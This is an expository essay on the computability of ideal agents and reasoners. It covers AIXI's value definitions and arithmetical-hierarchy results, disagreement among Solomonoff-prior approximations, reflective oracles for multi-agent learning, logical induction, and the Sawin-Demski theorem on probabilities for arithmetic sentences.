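In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends. Action β earns a tiny reward ε, after which the world goes on forever with no more rewards. Let ε be 0.01 and the discount weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

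| Action | Recursive value | Original value |
|---|---|---|
| α: reward 1, then the end | 0.5 | 0 |
| β: reward 0.01, then nothing forever | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Under the original definition, AIXI in effect plans only for futures in which it survives forever. It assigns α no value because no history that starts with α reaches step 2. It therefore takes β and gets 1% of the reward it could have had. The loss grows as ε shrinks.

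This also makes its values harder to compute. As the horizon grows, new rewards raise the value and histories that have ended lower it, so the value no longer approaches its limit from one side. For each horizon, computing how much probability reaches it takes one limit, and letting the horizon grow takes a second. These two nested limits place the values in Δ3, and exact ties add another level. With a fixed, finite lifetime, the second limit is unnecessary, and the original definition is no harder to compute than the recursive one.

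The table gives the levels for an infinite horizon. A policy is hard for a level if every problem in that level reduces to determining which action the policy takes.

| Agent | Best policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI, recursive definition | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable probability measure | Δ2 | Δ1 |

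Leike and Hutter prove the hardness results for AIXI for universal machines that they construct for the purpose, and they leave open how far the results extend to other universal machines.

Leike and Hutter write that AIXI is not limit computable. For the original definition, this follows from Π2-hardness. For the recursive definition, their theorems prove only Σ1-hardness, which does not rule out a limit-computable policy. If exact ties between actions occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right actions for those histories in a table and converge on the right action after every other history, so exact recursive AIXI would be limit computable. How often ties occur is an open question, which Leike and Hutter raise for the original definition.

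### Why no AIXI is computable

One lower bound holds for every universal machine. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. We can build an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards.

The environment μ is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight, say 2<sup>−1000</sup>. In μ, AIXI never earns anything, because it never deviates from its own policy. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of that policy, so the value it expects approaches 0 and eventually falls below 2<sup>−1000</sup>. But the history never contradicts μ, so the weight of μ never falls below 2<sup>−1000</sup>, and in μ a deviation is worth 1. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at least 2<sup>−1000</sup>, which is more than AIXI expects from following its policy.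 AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

This argument doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal AIXI, because an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can ignore a gain of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. For that case, Leike and Hutter build an environment ν in which a wrong choice is expensive:

- At first, ν behaves exactly like AIXI's mixture ξ, until the observations spell out a number n.
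- If the agent then takes α, it earns 1/2 at every step forever.
- If it takes β, the environment runs program n before producing anything else. If the program halts, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. If it doesn't, no further observation ever comes.

The new mixture (1/2)ν + (1/8)ξ is also AIXI's prior for some universal machine. If program n halts, the ν term gives β an advantage of at least (1/2) × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. If it doesn't, the ν term gives α an advantage of (1/2) × (1/2 − 0) = 1/4. The ξ term can change this advantage by at most 1/8, because values lie between 0 and 1. The right action is therefore better by at least 1/8. A policy within ε = 1/9 of optimal can't choose the wrong action, so anyone who knows its actions can decide the halting problem.

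For the original definition, a similar environment makes the agent decide a Π2-complete problem. After action β, the environment gives a reward of 1 per step while it checks that program n halts on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. The world ends at the first input on which the program runs forever. Under the original definition, β therefore has nonzero value only if program n halts on every input. Tolerating small losses doesn't help here either, because the actions' values again differ by at least 1/8.

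### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit computable, or else it would be "useless to guide practical research". They reason that a limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any point to get a preliminary answer, and that this answer will be close to the right one if the algorithm has run for long enough. The ε-optimal recursive AIXI meets this standard, but the original AIXI doesn't.

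The history of AIXI suggests that the requirement is too strict. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI, four years before anyone showed that a version of it was limit computable. Their program used a finite horizon and a far smaller class of environments. Researchers can use an ideal to find a special case that a computer can handle, even if no program converges to the ideal. Meeting the requirement also doesn't guarantee a practical method. Perfect chess is computable by exhaustive search, but knowing this is little help to someone writing a chess program.

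A more specific objection is that limit computability gives no rate of convergence. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, distinguish it from estimability, which is a stronger property. A program can approximate an estimable function to any precision the user chooses in advance. If the function is only limit computable, the program eventually reaches that precision, but the user doesn't know when.

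An agent needs to know, because it meets each history only once and has to act before the limit. Suppose we give an anytime algorithm for AIXI a million steps of computing before its first action, two million before its second, and so on. The result is a computable policy, as it would be with any other computable schedule. By the construction with ε = 1/9, this policy chooses wrongly for infinitely many n and loses at least 1/8 of the value each time. For example, suppose n stands for the five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. An agent that simulates it for a million steps and then assumes it never halts takes α and earns half of what it could.

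One could object that these are worst cases and the agent may never see such a number. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so to be within ε of the best value from its first step, an agent needs the right actions for only finitely many histories. A finite table can hold those actions, so some program is good enough. But this doesn't help anyone find the table, just as any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable by a program with the right answer built in, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

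I think the requirement that an ideal be limit computable is best treated as a filter. Every program that tries to approximate an ideal that fails this requirement will fail to converge on some questions. Even when an ideal meets it, we can't tell from the arithmetical hierarchy how good the approximations will be after a realistic amount of computing.

### Approximations that never agree

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises the further problem that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. The shortest program for "zeros forever" is shorter than the one for "ten zeros, then ones" on some machines and longer on others, so after ten zeros two machines' priors may predict different symbols.

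Defenders of the prior reply that the effect of choosing one universal machine over another disappears as data accumulate. Each machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length, so each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the predictions of two such priors converge to each other with probability 1. When someone objects that the prior is uncomputable, they reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

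The argument uses a construction Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p, there is a sequence that starts with 0 and then always continues with the symbol to which p gives the lower probability, or with 0 if both are equally likely. The sequence is computable, but p never gives its next symbol a probability above 1/2, so p gives the whole sequence probability 0. For example, if p models every symbol as a fair coin toss, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, …, and even after a billion zeros p still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2.

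Another computable prior may give this sequence a positive probability. A prior that gives endless zeros probability 1 will disagree with the coin-tossing prior forever, even if every observation is a zero. Neth also cites a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives a positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, then the first gives a positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. We could accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability 0, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

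An approximation that uses more computing power over time can avoid Putnam's construction only if no program can calculate the schedule by which its computing power grows. If the schedule is computable, the approximation's predictions together form a single computable prior, and the construction applies to that prior.

A better reply is to accept the loss and limit it. Consider all sequences that some program can generate within a given time limit, such as n² steps for the nth symbol. A computable prior can give every one of them a positive probability. Two priors that do this will both learn to predict any such sequence, so their predictions on it will converge. Putnam's sequence for such a prior takes longer to compute than the limit allows, because each symbol requires working out what the prior predicts. This reply therefore assumes that the world is easier to compute than the agent's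 predictions. Neth treats an approximation as an arbitrary computable prior, which is enough to show that agreement isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show that carefully chosen approximations will disagree about anything we are likely to observe.

The choice of universal machine matters for AIXI even without approximations. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias of its prior. It generally learns only the consequences of the actions it takes. Two AIXIs with different universal machines may each be convinced that the action the other prefers is dangerous, and so never try it and find out whether it is.

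Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp acts like AIXI, except that it explores for a while whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information by doing so. With suitable discounting, the average gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to 0 in every computable random environment. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version with the same guarantee. But the guarantee only compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. If BayesExp explores its way into a cell it can't leave, it still meets the guarantee by doing as well as possible inside the cell.

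### Agents that model one another

The assumption that the world is easier to compute than the agent fails when the world contains other agents of the same kind. A world with a second AIXI isn't in the first one's set of possible environments, because no program can compute what the second one will do.

In game theory this is the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A Bayesian player learns to predict the others if its prior gives their actual strategies a positive probability. So we want a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe the others' strategies come from that class. The class of all computable strategies doesn't work, because the best response to a mixture of them may be uncomputable.

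Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, including those of programs that query the oracle. Normally, a program could refute such an oracle by querying it about the program's own output and then doing the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong.

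The class of strategies that programs can carry out with this oracle includes all computable strategies and best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. If the players know the game and play it repeatedly, their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If they don't know the game, their play also converges when they use Thompson sampling, in which each player from time to time draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it.

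Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so these strategies are too. An ideal agent therefore needn't lie above Δ2 to reason about equals that are also reasoning about it. But the players must use the same oracle, and the objection about rates also applies here. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this work with agents that also predict their own actions. They find that such agents can cooperate where classical game theory recommends defection.

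### Other goals, and another reading of the missing probability

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from maximising rewards to maximising any continuous utility function on histories. To do this, they have to decide what the missing probability means. If it is the chance that the world ends, the utility function must also score finite histories. But they know of no strong argument that it matches the agent's chance of dying. The missing probability arises because some programs in the mixture stop making predictions, so they suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next.

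An agent can act under such ignorance by assuming the worst and assigning the missing probability to the continuation with the lowest utility. This calculation is known as the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as the end of the world. The recursive value function is therefore a special case of the Choquet integral.

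With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different actions. In one of their examples, a careful action earns 1 at every step. A risky action earns 2, but before each reward there is a 1/2 chance that the observations stop. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The last two columns of the table show the effect of subtracting 1 from every reward.

| Reading of the missing probability | Careful | Risky | Careful, rewards lowered by 1 | Risky, rewards lowered by 1 |
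|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world ends | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the missing probability means the end of the world, lowering all the rewards by the same amount reverses the agent's choice. Under the other reading, the risky action is better by 1/3 with either set of rewards, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step under the original rewards.

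How we interpret the missing probability also affects computability. Suppose the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then also approximate the best worst-case value from below. This makes the value Σ1, which is a stronger property than Δ2. If the missing probability means the end of the world, approximation from below can fail. For example, when rewards can be negative, running the programs in the mixture for longer can reveal further losses, so an estimate may have to come down.

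This doesn't lower the level of ε-optimal AIXI. The Σ1 result applies to values before the agent has observed anything, and dividing by the probability of a history usually destroys the property. The agent can skip the division when it compares actions, since the divisor is the same for all of them. But it can approximate the values only from below, so in general its choice of the higher one is right only in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

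## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall in *Logical Induction* that Yitang Zhang's bound on prime gaps tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and they ask how much it should rise. Ordinary probability theory can't answer this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, a reasoner following this rule would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

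So suppose the reasoner breaks the rules at first and corrects itself as computations finish. On each day n, a program outputs a probability P<sub>n</sub>(φ) for any sentence φ of arithmetic, and as n grows these probabilities approach a limit P(φ). The limits are coherent if they follow two rules, relative to axioms such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever the axioms prove φ.
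- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ aren't both true.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) recounts Haim Gaifman's 1964 result that coherent probabilities are weighted mixtures of complete consistent theories. For each statement of arithmetic, a complete consistent theory contains either the statement or its negation, though not always the true one. If theories with a total weight of 0.7 contain the twin prime conjecture, its probability is 0.7.

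Coherence forces the limit for a true Σ1 sentence to be 1, because a finite calculation proves it. For the same reason, a false Π1 sentence has limit 0. But if a Π1 sentence is true and PA doesn't prove it, some complete consistent theories contain its negation, and coherence alone allows any limit from 0 to 1.

### Learning from instances

Goldbach's conjecture has passed every check so far, and most people would take this as evidence for it. A natural requirement is that a reasoner's probability for a true Π1 sentence approach 1 as the reasoner checks more and more instances.

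This is a special case of the Gaifman condition, which applies to any formula ψ, however many quantifiers it contains:

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n))

If "for all x, ψ(x)" is a true Π1 sentence, PA proves each finite conjunction on the right, so each conjunction has probability 1, and therefore the sentence does too.

Coherence doesn't guarantee this. A complete consistent theory can contain ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, and also "there is an x for which ψ(x) fails". Such a theory describes a structure with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2, …, and ψ fails for at least one of these. A coherent reasoner may give such theories some probability.

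At full strength, the Gaifman condition leaves no room for uncertainty. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that coherent probabilities that satisfy it are 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. The proof climbs the hierarchy:

1. A true Π1 sentence has probability 1, as above.
2. A true Σ2 sentence, "there is an m such that for all n, R(m, n)", has a witness m. The sentence "for all n, R(m, n)" for that m is a true Π1 sentence with probability 1, and it implies the Σ2 sentence, which therefore has probability 1 too.
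3. Every instance of a true Π2 sentence is a true Σ1 sentence with probability 1. So the finite conjunctions have probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the Π2 sentence.

The same steps work at every higher level. But Alfred Tarski proved that no condition in the arithmetical hierarchy defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. These probabilities therefore lie above every level, and no program can approach them, even with many nested limits.

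### A reasoner that already knows arithmetic

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accept this consequence. Their reasoner is uncertain only about the empirical world. They add predicates such as "the nth toss lands heads" to the language of arithmetic, and consider possible worlds that differ in the tosses but all satisfy true arithmetic. Every arithmetical sentence therefore has probability 1 or 0 from the start.

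An assignment of probabilities to statements about a sequence of coin tosses is called computable if a program can compute the probabilities for combinations of individual tosses. Those probabilities determine all the others, which the program does not have to compute. For a fair coin this is easy, because any particular results for five tosses have probability 1/32.

Gaifman and Snir call a reasoner dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences probability 0, because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. For example, the fair-coin reasoner is dogmatic about "every toss lands heads". Gaifman and Snir prove that a less dogmatic reasoner needs probabilities that are harder to define.

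Mercier and colleagues object that this notion of computability covers only sentences that hardly use arithmetic. The objection is fair if the aim is to reason about mathematics. Gaifman and Snir's reasoner gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether it is true.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A program might satisfy the natural demand for Π1 sentences without satisfying the whole Gaifman condition. In July 2013, at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem about computable processes whose probabilities converge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if such a reasoner becomes certain of true Π1 sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties", it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short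 true Π2 sentences. MIRI released the result in December 2014.

Two mild coherence rules are enough to reconstruct the proof. First, P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ). Second, "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is at least as probable as ψ(k), for each number k.

1. Using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence G that is true exactly when P<sub>n</sub>(G) is below 0.01 on infinitely many days. A program computes P<sub>n</sub>(G), so G has Π2 form: for every day m there is a later day n with P<sub>n</sub>(G) < 0.01.
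2. Suppose G is false. Then there is a day m after which P<sub>n</sub>(G) is never below 0.01, so P(G) is at least 0.01.
3. In that case, "P<sub>n</sub>(G) is at least 0.01 for all n after m" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limit is 1. It is also an instance of the Σ2 sentence "not G". So P(not G) = 1 and P(G) = 0, which contradicts step 2.
4. Therefore G is true. Its probability is below 0.01 on infinitely many days, and since the probabilities converge, P(G) is at most 0.01.

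We can replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number. We can even construct a sentence G<sub>0</sub> that is true exactly when, for every positive threshold, P<sub>n</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>) falls below that threshold infinitely often. By the same argument, G<sub>0</sub> is true and its limiting probability is exactly 0.

The argument depends mainly on the demand about Π1 sentences, which is used in step 3. This demand makes the reasoner certain of every true Σ2 sentence, so every false Π2 sentence gets probability 0. If every true Π2 sentence got a positive probability, a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when its limit is positive. But "the limit is positive" is a Σ2 statement, because it means that there are k and m such that P<sub>n</sub>(φ) ≥ 1/k for all n after m. The question "does p halt on every input?" would then be Σ2, which is impossible because it is Π2-complete.

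This second argument shows that the problem extends beyond self-referential sentences. For infinitely many programs that halt on every input, the reasoner's probability that they do so approaches 0. If there were only finitely many such programs, a table could list them, and the question of whether a program halts on every input would still be Σ2.

The probabilities a reasoner can assign also depend on what it can compute. With a halting oracle, it could take all true Π1 sentences as axioms and still give every true Π2 sentence a positive probability.

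If we require full coherence instead of the two mild rules, no computable process can meet the demand, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Let H be a sentence about the reasoner's probability for H. Since this probability converges, it eventually stays at or below 2/3, or at or above 1/3, or both. Let H state that the first condition begins to hold permanently no later than the second, and let H′ state that the second begins to hold permanently strictly before the first. Exactly one of these sentences is true, and both are Σ2, so the true one has limit 1. If H is true, then P(H) = 1, although the probability of H stays at or below 2/3. If H′ is true, full coherence gives P(H) = 0, although the probability of H stays at or above 1/3. Both cases are impossible.

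### Turning down a good bet

The theorem has a consequence for betting that is not part of Sawin and Demski's result. Suppose an agent bets according to probabilities that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and its probability for G<sub>0</sub> on day n is 1/n. Every day from day 20 onwards, a seller offers a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if G<sub>0</sub> is true.

On day 20 the agent values the ticket at 0.05 and refuses to buy it. On every later day it values the ticket less and refuses again. But G<sub>0</sub> is true, so the ticket is worth 1, and the agent forever turns down a profit of 0.90. Lowering the price to 0.001 doesn't help, because the agent refuses that price from day 1,001 onwards.

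Someone who knows that the agent satisfies the assumptions can prove G<sub>0</sub> and would buy the ticket. The agent can't use this proof, because if it became and stayed confident of G<sub>0</sub>, G<sub>0</sub> would be false.

Ordinary tickets have the same problem as tickets about the agent's own beliefs, which may seem contrived. Suppose each ticket pays 1 if a given server's program answers every request. For infinitely many servers whose programs do so, the agent ends up refusing the ticket at any fixed price above 0.

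### Giving up certainty about true Π1 sentences

A reasoner that drops the demand can have coherent limits. In a simple method described by Mercier and colleagues, the reasoner goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. A halting oracle can check this, so the resulting complete theory is limit computable. Mixing several such theories that start from different assumptions about the empirical world gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that change with evidence.

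They also prove that no coherent probabilities are computable. If some were, a program could go through the sentences, choosing φ or "not φ" each time so that all its choices together kept a positive probability. The chosen sentences would form a computable, complete, consistent extension of PA, and no such extension exists. They conclude that limit-computable probabilities are as useless to us as undefinable ones, because we never know how close the current estimate is.

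Logical induction is a reason to think this is too harsh. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. As trading goes on, a theorem prover slowly lists theorems. A trader is a program that chooses each day's trades in polynomial time. It exploits the market if, over the outcomes that the theorems so far leave open, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains aren't. A logical inductor is a market that no trader exploits, and they construct a computable one.

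The prices have to converge. If the price of φ fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.50 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and make at least 0.10 each time. The limiting prices are coherent for a similar reason. If φ and "not φ" together cost 0.90 in the limit, a trader could buy both every day and make about 0.10 on each pair.

A logical inductor also makes useful predictions before the limit. For any efficiently computable list of theorems, its price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. But the guarantee gives no useful bound on how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

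A logical inductor avoids Sawin and Demski's result because of the non-dogmatism theorem, by which P(φ) < 1 unless the axioms prove φ, and P(φ) > 0 unless they refute it. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence approached 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below $1/2, another when it fell below $1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would keep collecting shares, each of which could still turn out to be worth $1, and so would exploit the market.

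By Gödel's theorem, some true Π1 sentences are unprovable, so the inductor's probabilities for them have limits below 1. If the axioms are those of PA, one example is "PA never proves 0 = 1". The inductor does learn finite versions of such sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor comes to trust its theorem prover to remain consistent for any specified period, however long. Similarly, if a program never halts and the axioms don't prove this, the inductor keeps a positive probability that the program halts, but learns to expect a halt only in the very distant future.

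The sentence G<sub>0</sub> is a case where the inductor fails to meet the demand. If G<sub>0</sub> were true, its price would approach 0. But PA doesn't refute true sentences, so by non-dogmatism the price can't approach 0. For a logical inductor over PA, G<sub>0</sub> is therefore false. Suppose the price of G<sub>0</sub> is never below 0.01 after day 1,000. The statement that this is so is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies "not G<sub>0</sub>". The limiting price of "not G<sub>0</sub>" is at most 0.99, so by coherence the limiting price of the Π1 sentence is also at most 0.99.

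The table compares the limits for true sentences.

| True sentence | Full Gaifman condition (not computable) | Demand for Π1 only, with the two mild rules | Logical inductor over PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Π1 | 1 | 1 | 1 if provable, otherwise between 0 and 1 |
| Σ2 | 1 | 1 | 1 if provable, otherwise between 0 and 1 |
| Π2 | 1 | 0 for some | 1 if provable, otherwise between 0 and 1 |

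An agent that bets with a logical inductor's prices also misses good bets. If its price for a true Π1 sentence converges to 0.99, it will end up refusing a ticket on that sentence at 0.995. But for every true sentence, there is some price low enough that the agent ends up accepting. This isn't guaranteed for Π2 sentences with the agent in the previous example. Giving up a little certainty about Π1 sentences seems like a much better choice.

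### Choosing the order of the proofs

Another way to assign probabilities is to start with a computable prior and update it by Bayes' rule on each newly proved theorem. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary who chooses the order of the proofs can move the reasoner's beliefs up and down forever without telling it anything false.

The simplest version, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0. Suppose the reasoner's probability for φ is 0.5. The adversary looks for a theorem ψ that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given φ. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise a program could separate provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether their probability given φ is above 1/2, and no program can separate them.

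The adversary then proves "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is one. Here is the effect if the reasoner thought ψ 40% likely given φ.

| Possibility | Before | After ruling out "φ and not ψ" |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 |
| φ and not ψ | 0.3 | 0 |
| not φ | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 |

The probability of φ falls from 0.5 to 0.29. Each such proof at least halves the odds of φ, so seven are enough to bring its probability from 0.5 to below 1%. Doing the same to "not φ" raises the probability of φ again. If φ is undecidable, the adversary can alternate between the two forever. If φ has a proof, the adversary can still make the reasoner almost certain that φ is false before revealing the proof.

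Demski's main theorem shows that reasoners can still be manipulated if they update on the fact that a sentence is provable instead of on the sentence itself. He later questioned this model of a limited reasoner in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. More worryingly, he points out, a reasoner with no adversary might mislead itself by its choice of what to prove next.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this. The prior includes a model of how the reasoner hears of theorems. The model starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. It draws sentences from μ one after another, discards any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and treats the resulting random sequence as the sequence of announced theorems. When the nth theorem is φ, the reasoner updates on "the nth announcement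 is φ", not merely on φ.

As long as the announcements don't settle φ, the next draw could be φ or "not φ". So if μ gives 0.02 to φ and 0.01 to "not φ", the reasoner's probability for φ stays between 0.02 and 0.99. Its probabilities converge, and the limits depend only on which theorems it eventually hears, not on their order. If it hears every theorem of PA and every logical truth, the limits are coherent. Like a logical inductor, it never becomes certain of an unprovable Π1 sentence.

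A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that this protection is weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have more than 0.01 each. For the others, these bounds still allow large swings. The large swings must eventually stop because the probabilities converge, but an agent may have to act before then.

Logical inductors also converge, in whatever order a computable theorem prover proves theorems. Demski's argument doesn't apply to them because they don't work by updating a fixed prior with Bayes' rule.

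*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* uses the same halving of odds to prove a limit on conditional probabilities, even uncomputable ones. Suppose a reasoner gives each sentence s a coherent probability given any consistent theory T, and follows the usual rules for conditioning. Then for some T it is certain of a sentence that T doesn't prove. The proof starts with a sentence s that the reasoner is unsure of and adds infinitely many axioms of the form "s implies r". Each one at least halves the odds of s, so the probability of s given all of them is 0, even though together they leave s undecided.

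Choosing these axioms requires knowing the reasoner's probabilities, so there may be no program that can list the axioms. But if a program can list a theory, and the theory is consistent with a logical inductor's axioms, then the inductor gives the whole theory a positive limiting probability, even if the theory has infinitely many axioms.
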